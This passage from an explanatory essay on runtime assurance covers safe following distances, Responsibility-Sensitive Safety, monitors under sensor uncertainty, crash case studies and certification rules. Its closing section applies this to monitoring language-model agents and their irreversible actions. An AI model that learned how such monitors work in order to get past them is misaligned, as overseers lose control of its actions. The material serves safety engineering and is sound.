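Earlier, the car's recoverable states at 20 m/s were those with a gap between 25 and 50 m. That assumed instant braking. Now suppose that 0.5 seconds pass before braking starts, and that during this time the primary controller may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the worst case the car travels

20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m

and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/16, or about 27.6 m, to stop. The total is 37.8 m, so half a second has used up about half of the recoverable band. The car crosses what remains in 0.6 seconds.

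On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², the car needs 65.4 m to stop with the delay and 50 m without it, so the whole band is fatal either way.

| Road and delay | Fatal below | Recoverable states, if the rule is a 50 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, no delay | 25 m | 25 m to 50 m |
| Dry, 0.5 s delay | 37.8 m | 37.8 m to 50 m |
| Wet, no delay | 50 m | None |
| Wet, 0.5 s delay | 65.4 m | None |

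In the last case, even a car that keeps the prescribed 50 m gap is already in a fatal state. A faster monitor would hardly help, because even instant braking would only just be enough. The car has to slow down beforehand to about 17 m/s, the highest speed at which a 50 m gap is sufficient.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, built this kind of calculation into a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

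d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a while it does so, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_f.

If the car in front is stationary, the last term is zero. With v_r = 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 8 m/s², the formula gives the same 37.8 m as before. If the front car is also moving at 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 10 m/s², it travels at least 20 m before it stops, so the safe distance falls to 17.8 m.

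RSS calls a situation *dangerous* when the distance is less than this. The car must then make a *proper response*:

- For the first ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a.
- After that it must brake at b or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous.
- If it comes to a stop while the situation is still dangerous, it must not start moving again.

A dangerous situation in this sense is not yet fatal. A car might enter one 37.8 m from a stationary obstacle and accelerate for the whole half-second response time. It would then be 27.6 m away and moving at 21 m/s, which leaves exactly enough distance to stop if it brakes immediately. Another car at the same speed and distance that has only just noticed the obstacle will hit it, so the state has to include how far the response has progressed.

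Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front. The car is not in danger at the start. If danger arises, the proper response either restores a safe distance or stops the car without a collision and keeps it stopped until the danger has passed. The car is then out of danger, and the same argument applies the next time danger arises. *Slow Down, Move Over* later used a theorem prover to check the rules for cars in a line, and translated the proved model into code in a way that preserves the proof.

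On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Two cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so danger begins when one drifts towards the other. The proper response is to stop drifting. If a car is closing in on another in its own lane, the proper response is to brake.

The guarantee depends on the front car braking no harder than b_f. If it can brake at 12 m/s², it stops in 16.7 m instead of 20 m, and the follower needs a gap of about 21 m instead of 17.8 m. Designers could avoid this problem by assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but then every follower would have to treat it as a stationary obstacle, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these numbers because they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

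RSS also departs from the strict definition of a fatal state. Its designers give the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy highway, which may have no way to escape if one of them swerves. By a worst-case definition, the car is already in a fatal state, and it could avoid such states only by staying parked. RSS instead requires that the car never cause a collision, and limits the worst case to what other drivers might reasonably do.

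That is a weaker guarantee, but something like it seems unavoidable on a public road. RSS partly makes up for it by requiring the car to help avoid a collision when someone else breaks the rules. If another driver keeps moving into the car's lane, the car must brake or swerve if it can do so without breaking its obligations to anyone else.

### Acting on what the monitor can observe

The safe-distance formula assumes that speeds and gaps are known, but a monitor has only measurements, and many states can produce the same measurements. To rule out fatal states, the monitor must leave the primary controller in charge only when every state consistent with its measurements is recoverable.

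Suppose the car on the dry road measures the gap to within 5 m. A reading of 42 m could mean that the true gap is 37 m, which is below the limit of 37.8 m, so the monitor has to brake. It can wait only while the reading is at least 42.8 m. The measurement error removes another 5 m from a recoverable band that was only 12.2 m wide.

An error in the assumed road surface affects the required following distance far more. RSS allows different braking figures for wet or icy roads, but the car has to identify which one applies. If it can't determine whether it can brake at 8 m/s² or only 4 m/s², it has to assume 4 m/s² and keep 65.4 m away, even if the road turns out to be dry.

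Recovery also requires a single action that works in every state the car might be in, not just a different one for each, because the car can't determine which of them it is in. For the pedestrian who may stop or keep walking, neither swerve works in both cases. Braking early helps in both, which is why it is often the best response to uncertainty.

A car can also be in a fatal state when the road it can see is empty. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Bozga and Sifakis (2024) give each car a visibility distance that depends on bends, obstacles and the weather. In fog that hides everything more than 30 m away, a stationary lorry might be 31 m ahead. With the half-second delay, the car can be sure of stopping in time only at speeds up to about 17 m/s on a dry road, or 13 m/s on a wet one.

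Better sensors would allow higher speeds, but they can't remove all the uncertainty, as Sifakis and Harel point out. Even a perfect camera can't show what a pedestrian will do next. Monitors therefore rely on assumptions about how other people will behave, and these can be their weakest part. The monitor that Musau and colleagues tested on model cars allowed for measurement errors but assumed that the other cars would keep their speed and direction for the next second.

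### When learned perception is wrong

Measurement error is manageable when engineers can put a bound on it. A bound on position error doesn't cover a neural network's failure to recognise a pedestrian, because the network then outputs an empty road rather than a wrong position. A monitor that relies on the same network's output will not detect the danger.

One remedy is a second monitor that checks whether the network's output can be trusted. Its *missed-detection rate* is the share of bad outputs it accepts, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs it rejects. Making the monitor stricter lowers the missed-detection rate but raises the false-alarm rate.

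Liang, Li and Srikant (2018) tested ways to detect images unlike those a neural network had learned from in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They set the detection threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images. In one test, a simple method based on the network's confidence missed 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, and their improved method missed 4.3%.

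That is a large improvement, but a car could not use such a detector to trigger its brakes. At ten camera pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means a false alarm every two seconds on average. Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce this to about one every 14 minutes if the errors were independent. However, successive pictures of the same odd-looking scene are likely to cause the same error, and waiting for two more pictures takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

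The test also measured the detection of unfamiliar pictures, which is a slightly different task, because a car needs to detect the network's mistakes. A network can get an unfamiliar picture right, and it can miss a pedestrian on a street much like those it trained on.

The fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what can happen when a system gives up reaction time to reduce false alarms. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the sensors of Uber's test car detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 m away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

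The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 19 m/s, so the pedestrian was at most 23 m away, about the stopping distance of the car in the earlier examples if its brakes acted instantly. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second at this point before braking, because it was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. The car had ample time to stop when its sensors first detected her, but it no longer had enough when the software predicted the collision.

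Another remedy is to use several kinds of sensor. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object, and say this lets them reach a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. This might work because two subsystems that each fail dangerously in one hour out of 30,000 would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, provided the failures are independent. Confirming a failure rate of one in 30,000 hours takes about 90,000 hours of failure-free data.

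But independence is hard to establish, and Butler and Finelli's objection to multiplying failure rates applies here too. If one failure in 1,000 affects both subsystems, for example because heavy rain blinds both the camera and the lidar, the combined failure rate is about 30 times the target.

Cars could also share what they see. *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, 2023) considers a junction where four vehicles have different distances and angles to a pedestrian, and warns that pooling more information does not always produce better knowledge. If every car adopts the view of the best-placed one, a mistake by that car misleads them all, but if they vote, badly placed cars can outvote the one that can see the pedestrian.

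For instance, suppose the best-placed of three cars misses the pedestrian 1% of the time and the other two miss her 20% of the time, independently. Relying on the best-placed car would miss her in 1% of cases, while a majority vote would miss her in 4.3%. If all three cars braked whenever any of them saw her, they would miss her in only 0.04% of cases, but they would also brake for any car's false alarm. Saidi leaves open which rule is best, and a real system would also have to allow for messaging delays.

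### Whether there is a safe state to return to

Even if a monitor detects every danger in time, the machine still needs a safe state it can reach. The backup states that Hobbs and colleagues describe differ in how long they last. A spacecraft can drift in a safe orbit without using fuel, but an aircraft in a holding pattern will eventually run out of it. Circling gains the aircraft time, but the recovery isn't complete until it lands. A drone with ten minutes of battery and no landing site within range is already in a fatal state, even if it is still flying normally.

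Regulators and standards bodies use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a self-driving car should retreat to. SAE J3016, the standard for levels of driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't or shouldn't continue its trip. California's 2018 rules for driverless cars instead use the term "low-risk operating condition", which does not in itself require the car to stop.

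Neither definition requires a minimal risk condition to be safe. Stopping in a motorway lane may well be less dangerous than driving on with a failed sensor, but it can still get someone killed. A minimal risk condition is therefore not necessarily a trustworthy state, so a car that reaches one may not have recovered in Sifakis's sense.

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, it may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre after ten seconds to stop the car, and it should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car travels 200 m during the wait and another 50 m while braking at that limit. This is reasonable when the car is approaching the end of the road it can handle, but much too slow for a nearby obstacle, so the regulation has a separate emergency manoeuvre for imminent collisions.

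A crash in San Francisco shows how pulling over, a standard fallback, can go wrong. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, the car stopped and then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 mph, before stopping again. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

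In a recall report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise explained that the car's software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The recall covered 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay in place after a similar crash.

Pulling over is a good recovery after another vehicle scrapes the car, but it is dangerous when a person is underneath. The car pulled over without determining which situation it was in. Staying put would have blocked a lane, but it would have done less harm. The case also shows why a monitor has to keep checking after the fallback begins. The car had already stopped, and its attempt to reach a safer state caused further harm.

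In the second incident, on 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and held up traffic, but there was no collision. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Waymo planned to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less hesitation.

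Stopping to request help is a sound fallback when one autonomous car cannot handle a situation, but it works less well when the same event affects the whole fleet. If 20 staff take 15 seconds per request, they can answer 80 requests a minute, so when 200 cars send requests at once, the last one waits two and a half minutes in the road. The stopped cars have avoided collisions but may be blocking an ambulance. Engineers who test the fallback on one car at a time would not find this problem.

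### When one vehicle's recovery depends on the others

A car's recovery can also put another vehicle in a fatal state. Suppose two cars with the same brakes are travelling at 20 m/s, 10 m apart, and the front one brakes hard for an obstacle. With the half-second delay from before, the rear car needs a gap of 12.8 m, so it will hit the car in front. RSS makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance, but this doesn't prevent the crash if that driver ignores the rule.

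The rules don't conflict if everyone follows them. In RSS, a car works out separately how each neighbour limits its acceleration, and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on choosing the rules carefully. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

Marius Bozga and Sifakis obtain collective safety in a different way in *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems*. The vehicles and the central coordinator that reserves road for them each follow an *assume-guarantee contract*, like the components of the rover described earlier. If f is the length of a vehicle's free stretch and B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v, the contracts for each cycle are:

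- *Vehicle*: if B(v) ≤ f at the start, the vehicle moves in such a way that it can still stop within the stretch at the end.
- *Coordinator*: if every vehicle has stayed within its stretch and the unused parts do not cross, the coordinator hands out new stretches that do not cross, each at least as long as what the vehicle had left.

Together these give the inductive invariant that every vehicle can stop within its own stretch and no two stretches cross. The vehicles' contract preserves the first part as they move, and the coordinator's contract preserves both parts when the coordinator updates the stretches. Therefore no two vehicles collide, however many there are, and proving this doesn't require checking every combination of their positions and speeds.

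In the paper's illustration, vehicles brake at 3.4 m/s² and choose a new action every second. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s with 30 m of free road ahead needs 14.7 m to stop. If it holds its speed for a second, it will have 20 m left, which is still enough. If the coordinator has not extended the free stretch by then, the vehicle has to brake, because another second at that speed would leave only 10 m.

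The coordinator is never allowed to take back road it has already reserved for a vehicle. If the radio link fails, the vehicle can still stop safely within that stretch, as long as the coordinator keeps it reserved.

These contracts alone would allow every vehicle to stand still forever. Bozga and Sifakis therefore also require the coordinator to give at least one vehicle enough room to start if all of them have stopped. For the vehicles in the illustration, about 2.2 m is enough. This ensures that some vehicle is always moving, but a particular vehicle could still wait indefinitely.

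The vehicles use traffic rules to decide which goes first. At an all-way stop, the vehicle that has waited longest goes first, and a fixed order of priority between the entrances settles ties. The fixed order would end the standoff in which four cars arrive together and wait for one another.

Bozga and Sifakis (2024) use no central coordinator, because ordinary traffic has none. Each car drives by what it can see, and traffic rules determine how cars share the road. They reduce driving to three kinds of situation: following a road, merging into another and crossing a junction. In each, the car needs to consider only the vehicle ahead and one that might cross its path. It approaches at a speed from which it can still give way, then accelerates once the way is clear. They prove that a car that is safe in each kind of situation is safe over a whole journey, if the changes from one to the next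 meet some simple timing conditions.

This result is attractive because it replaces an endless list of traffic scenarios with three. To reach it, Bozga and Sifakis assume that a separate perception module supplies a correct map of the surroundings, that the car's braking and acceleration capabilities are known, and that other road users obey the traffic rules.

The Tempe car would have violated the first assumption, a car on unexpected ice violates the second, and people violate the third every day. For example, a driver who runs a red light can hit a car that has done everything the proof requires. Designers can rely less on the third assumption by making cars slow down at green lights in case someone runs the red. But every such precaution makes the cars slower, and a car that allowed for every possible offence would never enter a junction.

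## What must still be proved, and how safety mechanisms fail

Runtime assurance moves the burden of proof from the primary controller to the parts that supervise it. If one of those parts is wrong, there may be nothing behind it to catch the mistake. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and point out that a monitor for the monitor would need a monitor of its own. The chain has to end in parts that engineers can verify before deployment. They have to establish six things:

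| Trusted part | What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It triggers an override before the system leaves the safe set | It relies on a faulty sensor, or its rule is wrong |
| Switch | The backup's commands reach the machine when the monitor triggers it | It sticks, or returns control too early |
| Backup controller | It avoids fatal states from wherever it may take over | The wind is stronger than the designers assumed |
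| Isolation | The primary controller cannot disable, delay or bypass the other parts | Both run on one computer, and it crashes |
| Timing | Every check and handover finishes by its deadline | A burst of signals keeps the processor busy |
| Model behind the safe set | The machine performs at least as well as the model assumes | The brakes wear out |

Even a one-line monitor needs checking. In a worked example by Hobbs and colleagues, h(x) is zero on the boundary of the safe set and positive inside it, and the printed rule gives control to the backup when h(x) ≥ ε, where ε is a small margin. Taken literally, this rule would run the backup deep inside the safe set and the primary controller near the boundary. The surrounding text shows that they meant the opposite. The reversed inequality is harmless in a tutorial, but in a real monitor it would remove the protection near the boundary, where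 the system needs it.

### Whether the burden grows with the primary controller

Hobbs and colleagues claim that safety verification "does not become more difficult as the primary controller grows more complex". The reasoning is sound within its limits, because the proof covers every command the machine can carry out, regardless of what issued it.

*Approaches for Software Verification of an Emergency Recovery System* (Becker, Neumair and colleagues, 2015) describes a parachute system for small drones that is a favorable case for the claim. It treats the drone as a black box and needs only a connection to its power supply. If the drone tilts too far or falls too fast, the system cuts the power and releases the parachute, whether the cause is a broken propeller or a bug in the flight software. A manufacturer could replace the flight software with something a thousand times larger without invalidating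 the proof about the parachute's software.

But the proof also assumes limits on what the primary controller can make the machine do. The car described earlier could accelerate at up to 3 m/s², so at 20 m/s its monitor had to intervene at any gap below 27.8 m. If a software update allows the motor to deliver 5 m/s², the threshold must rise to 28.3 m, and a monitor still set to 27.8 m may intervene too late.

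The claim also fails if the primary controller can affect safety without going through the monitor. For example, it might overload a shared processor and delay the monitor's next check. The two might also share a component, such as a vision network used by both a car's planner and its monitor. Engineers who replace that network also change the monitor and have to assure it again.

Systems that reconfigure themselves during operation have a similar problem. Diemert and Weber (2022), in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, call an adaptation safe only if neither the new configuration nor any step taken to reach it contributes to a hazard. They give the example of a delivery robot on a pavement. Adapting its voice control to a local accent is unlikely to make it less safe, but adapting the function that finds the edge of the pavement could send it into traffic, and a monitor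 that uses the same function would not detect the error.

In practice, the burden probably grows most because people give a more capable controller a harder job. A warehouse robot's monitor may only need to track shelves and workers, and its backup can stop the robot. If a better controller allows the company to send the robot onto public roads, the model has to include traffic, rain and level crossings, and stopping is no longer always safe. Hobbs and colleagues are therefore right that the burden does not depend on the size of the primary controller when the machine and its job are fixed, but it does depend on the machine, the task and the surroundings.

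### Proofs of monitors and recoveries

*Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* covers a monitor's timing and its backup together. In one scenario, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing at up to 10 m/s. The researchers grade its state by the distance left over after full braking, measured in seconds of travel at the current speed:

- *safer*: at least three seconds to spare
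- *safe*: between two and three seconds
- *unsafe*: between one and two seconds
- *bad*: less than one second.

The backup takes over when the car drops to "safe". It then has to return the car to "safer" within a fixed number of checks, without passing through "bad".

The interval between checks matters because the monitor cannot detect what happens during it. A car might enter and leave a bad state between two checks that both look acceptable. It might also drop straight from "safer" to "unsafe", so the backup starts from a worse state than its proof assumes. The researchers therefore prove that neither can happen when the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. They also prove that a single recovery always succeeds. By induction, the system then recovers every time, however long the journey.

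The software represents speeds and positions by symbols instead of particular numbers and searches for a counterexample to the property. If a complete search finds none, the property holds in all of the infinitely many situations the scenario covers.

The first attempt to prove recovery failed. The counterexample was a car moving very slowly about half a metre from the crossing. At 0.2 m/s, for instance, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within 3 mm, but the definition of "safer" required about 60 cm. Although the car was in no danger, this definition left it almost no way to recover. The researchers changed the definition so that very slow or distant cars always count as "safer". The software then proved, in about ten minutes, that the car recovers within five checks, or half a second. It also found a case in which four checks were not enough.

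Recovery still worked when the sensors' estimate of the pedestrian's position could be off by up to 12.5% of the distance between the car and the pedestrian, but not when the error could reach 33%.

Following another car was harder. If the car in front braked at no more than 2 m/s², the proof of recovery took less than a minute. At 5 m/s², recovery succeeded only with a backup that always braked as hard as possible. The guarantee was still incomplete, because the proof covering the time between checks did not finish within the one-hour limit. That proof also did not finish at 8 m/s², which is an emergency stop and the most important case for a following driver.

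These proofs are about models. Becker and colleagues had already tried to verify the actual program in their drone parachute, about 2,500 lines of C on a processor with 2 kB of memory. They used a bounded model checker, which examines every execution up to a set number of loop repetitions. The checker ran out of memory after three hours.

They then rewrote the program as three consecutive phases, initialization, self-check and detection, and verified each one separately. Verifying a phase included showing that the values it passed on lay within certain ranges, and they assumed those ranges when verifying the next phase. The three checks took 16, 14 and 28 minutes.

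A proof tool's output can be very misleading. In an early run, the checker reported on 351 properties, but 349 of them concerned code that it had classified as unreachable. A hardware signal starts that code, but the checker had no description of the signal. It counted properties of unreachable code as verified, so the emergency detection seemed correct only because it was classified as unreachable. Becker and colleagues had to describe the hardware to the checker, partly by hand. They also added a test for contradictory assumptions, because such assumptions would make any property appear true.

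Timing needed its own analysis. The detection loop runs every 5 milliseconds and takes at most 2.89 milliseconds, including interruptions. That limit would not hold if a broken radio receiver sent a constant stream of signals, so the program measures how often signals arrive and ignores a source that sends too many.

The verification found a deadlock, several arithmetic overflows and a timing error that produced the wrong rate of descent. Some of these faults had appeared sporadically in test flights, but nobody had been able to explain them. This is good evidence that even a small backup is worth verifying. However, the parachute needs about 10 m of height to slow the drone to 4.5 m/s, so a drone whose motors fail at 5 m is in a fatal state even if all its software is correct.

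*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store and has a "safety wrapper" between its navigation software and its motors. The wrapper slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold, stops it at a higher one, and ignores operators' commands in both cases. Model checking of all 209 states in the wrapper's model showed that it never gets stuck and always responds in the same way to the same sequence of events. Adding timing to the model left the number of states unchanged but increased the number of transitions from 415 to 624.

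The researchers also model the mission with probabilities for events such as radiation spikes. Whenever an engineer changes a property to be checked, their software reruns the analysis and rebuilds that part of the safety case. This removes a source of copying errors and makes the safety case less likely to describe an outdated version of the robot.

But it will also copy a badly written property into the safety case. One property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its slower mode, but the formula requires only that the two occur together at least once. A robot that ignored nine warnings and responded to the tenth could satisfy it. The researchers also wrote a stricter requirement that ties each reading to the right speed, so the robot doesn't depend on the weaker formula. They leave to future work the runtime monitors that would check the proofs'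 assumptions during a mission.

### Protective functions that caused harm

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 ft when it suddenly pitched down twice in less than three minutes. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2011 final report, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

An aircraft can stall if its wing meets the air at too steep an angle. To prevent this, the flight computers push the nose down when this *angle of attack* gets too high. The A330 has three sources of angle-of-attack data, and one of them had begun to send brief, wildly wrong values. To guard against such spikes, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds after detecting one. But if another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, they could accept it as real. This happened, and the computers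 pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not stalling.

The flaw was in the rule for combining the three sources, so having three did not protect against it. The bureau knew of no other case in which the flaw had affected the flight path in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft.

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the tail surface to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, which left it less protected against bad data. On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was reading about 21° too high. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

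Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the investigators' preliminary report, the left sensor read 74.5° while the right one read about 15°. Comparing the two would have exposed the fault immediately.

Boeing had relied on pilots to correct a mistaken MCAS activation, but had left the system out of the flight manual. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation in a simulator. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. The redesigned system, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved in November 2020, compares both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by 5.5° or more. It also acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the controls.

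A system can be guaranteed to avoid fatal states only if the boundary of those states is known, danger is detected in time, a recovery is available and the safety mechanism works. In all three flights the engineers knew roughly where a stall begins, so the boundary was not the problem. On Flight 72 the safety mechanism failed because the monitor accepted false data. The pilots could still recover, and had 37,000 ft in which to do so.

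The 737 MAX flights violated the same condition, as well as the recovery condition. Pushing the nose down is the right response to a stall at a safe height, but it is deadly for an aircraft that has just taken off and is flying normally. If the pilots count as the backup for a faulty MCAS, timely detection also failed, because they had to diagnose a system that many of them had never heard of.

A backup therefore has to be safe both when it is needed and when the monitor triggers it by mistake. The developers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground collision system, considered mistaken activation. For example, a failed navigation unit might report the wrong attitude, causing the system to roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that guard against such mistakes. The system must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, or during landing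 or aerial refuelling, and the pilot must be able to interrupt it.

When a competent pilot is flying, a safety monitor that develops a fault does well to switch off. In a driverless car, that would leave an unproved controller in charge with no protection. The car should instead stop somewhere safe as soon as its monitor fails, while its brakes still work. Becker and colleagues' parachute follows this principle. An electromagnet holds it shut, so a loss of power releases it.

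### Residual risk and shared causes

Suppose a primary controller needs rescue once in 1,000 hours, and the rescue fails once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the two rates, as before, gives a fatal rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. To reach aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers could improve the rescue until it fails only once in a million attempts, or improve the primary controller until it needs rescue only once in 100,000 hours. Improving the primary controller reduces the remaining risk, though it doesn't make the proof any easier.

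Dividing the problem this way saves testing time only if engineers can stage emergencies instead of waiting for them. Showing a failure rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about 3 million successful rescues. If emergencies occur once every 1,000 hours, waiting for that many takes 3 billion hours, as long as demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly. A hundred test rigs that each staged one emergency a minute would finish in three weeks, but the result would apply to real emergencies only if the staged ones were like them.

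Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS is 98% reliable. If this means that it works 98% of the times it is needed, it prevents all but one in 50 of the crashes it was built to prevent. That is well worth having in a fighter, but a requirement of at most one failure in a million is 20,000 times stricter.

Mistaken interventions add a second source of risk. If they happen at a rate s and a fraction q of them are fatal, the total rate is

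λp + sq,

where λ is how often the system needs rescue and p is the probability that the rescue fails. Suppose one mistaken intervention in 100 is fatal. To keep their contribution below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor may make such a mistake only once in 10 million hours. A more sensitive monitor lowers p but usually raises s, so designers cannot make a system safe just by making it quicker to intervene.

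The product λp is correct only if p is the probability that the rescue fails *when the system needs it*. Engineers may instead measure how often the rescue fails across all conditions. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time but accounts for 90% of emergencies, and the rescue fails once in 1,000 attempts in fog and once in a million otherwise. Tests at random times would find about one failure in 91,000 attempts. In real emergencies, the rescue would fail about once in 1,100 attempts, or roughly 80 times as often.

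Some causes trigger the emergency and disable the rescue at the same time. If this is true of a fraction β of emergencies, the fatal rate is

λ(β + (1 − β)p).

With one emergency per 1,000 hours, a rescue that otherwise fails once in a million attempts, and β = 1%, the rate is about 10⁻⁵ per hour. This is 10,000 times the target, and making the rescue more reliable in other situations would barely change it. Meeting the target would require that fewer than one emergency in a million have a shared cause. Nobody can confirm a fraction that small by testing, so it has to be justified by an argument about the design.

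Becker and colleagues show that the drone crashes only if at least two things go wrong, and they treat those failures as statistically independent. That assumption is a weakness, because a branch that breaks a propeller may also tangle the parachute.

Writing the software twice doesn't ensure independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, probably because some cases are hard for every programmer.

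Engineers can look for shared causes of failure by checking what the primary controller and the safety mechanism have in common, such as a sensor, a power supply, a clock or a mistaken assumption. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone whose developers carried out this kind of *dependent failure analysis*. If the drone loses its signal, it has to find its own way back without satellite navigation, which doesn't work in the mine. If it located itself by radio, losing the signal would both cause the emergency and stop the drone from finding its way back.

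### What aviation regulators accept

In 2017, the standards body ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for runtime assurance. It originally applied to drones, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. The standard describes an arrangement much like Simplex for complex functions that engineers cannot assure in the usual way. A manufacturer that follows it has evidence to show a regulator, but this does not amount to approval.

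For large passenger aircraft, an FAA rule of August 2024 requires that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable, which in practice means about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and that no single failure can cause one. A protective function that depends on one sensor therefore cannot be approved if its errors could be catastrophic. Boeing had classified an erroneous MCAS activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to correct it.

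A trusted monitor can lower the standard that the primary controller has to meet, but not remove it. ARP4754A, a guideline that the FAA has recognised since 2011, sets levels of development rigour from A, the strictest, to E. If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to fail, one can be developed to level A and the other to a lower level, but no lower than C. A primary controller paired with a level A monitor must therefore still meet at least level C, which requires software to have requirements that engineers can trace and test, and a neural network has no obvious equivalent.

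Regulators have approved automatic backups built from conventional software. In 2020, the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which can land a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. As with Auto GCAS, the primary controller is a trained human.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, addresses learned components. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn in service, and it recommends starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods and does not give manufacturers one they can already use for certification.

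The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance in its March 2024 concept paper, which covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA asks developers for evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished model. If some risk remains because nobody can fully explain the model, developers can monitor its output and fall back on a conventional system. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, which was open for comment until February 2026. EASA's approach uses runtime assurance to supplement evidence about the learned component, not to replace it.

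## Whether the approach works for AI agents that act through software

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by repeatedly calling a language model. The model reads the task and proposes an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending an email. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text the model reads next (its *context*), and calls the model again. The model is the primary controller and, like the neural network that drove the car in earlier examples, has no proof of correctness. Engineers can put a monitor between the model and its tools, much as Simplex puts one between a planner and the brakes, but deciding what the monitor should check is harder.

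### How irreversible effects make a state fatal

A car's monitor can use equations of motion to calculate where the car will be in a tenth of a second, but no such equations exist for the effects of a computer command. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single command can start a script whose file and network operations are difficult to predict from the command's text. An agent that writes and runs programs can also do anything its access rights allow, rather than choosing from a fixed set of actions such as steering, accelerating and braking.

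Time is usually less of a problem for software agents than for physical systems. A car 25 m from an obstacle has to brake immediately, but an agent can often wait an hour for someone's approval without making anything worse. Exceptions include a purchase with a deadline and a transfer that has left one account but not yet reached the other.

A state is fatal for these agents mostly because it includes an effect that nobody can undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the outside world. The program can always roll back the context by deleting text, but it can only partly roll back the world. If an agent reads a customer's home address by mistake, the program can delete the address from the context, but this no longer helps once the agent has posted the address on a public website.

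Some irreversible actions are what the user wants, such as paying the right invoice. The resulting state is fatal only if the effect also violates a safety requirement, so a monitor that blocked every irreversible action would prevent the agent from paying bills. Reversible actions can still be unsafe. If doctors must always be able to see a hospital's schedule, deleting it violates that requirement even if the hospital can restore it within an hour.

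### An agent with access to a database

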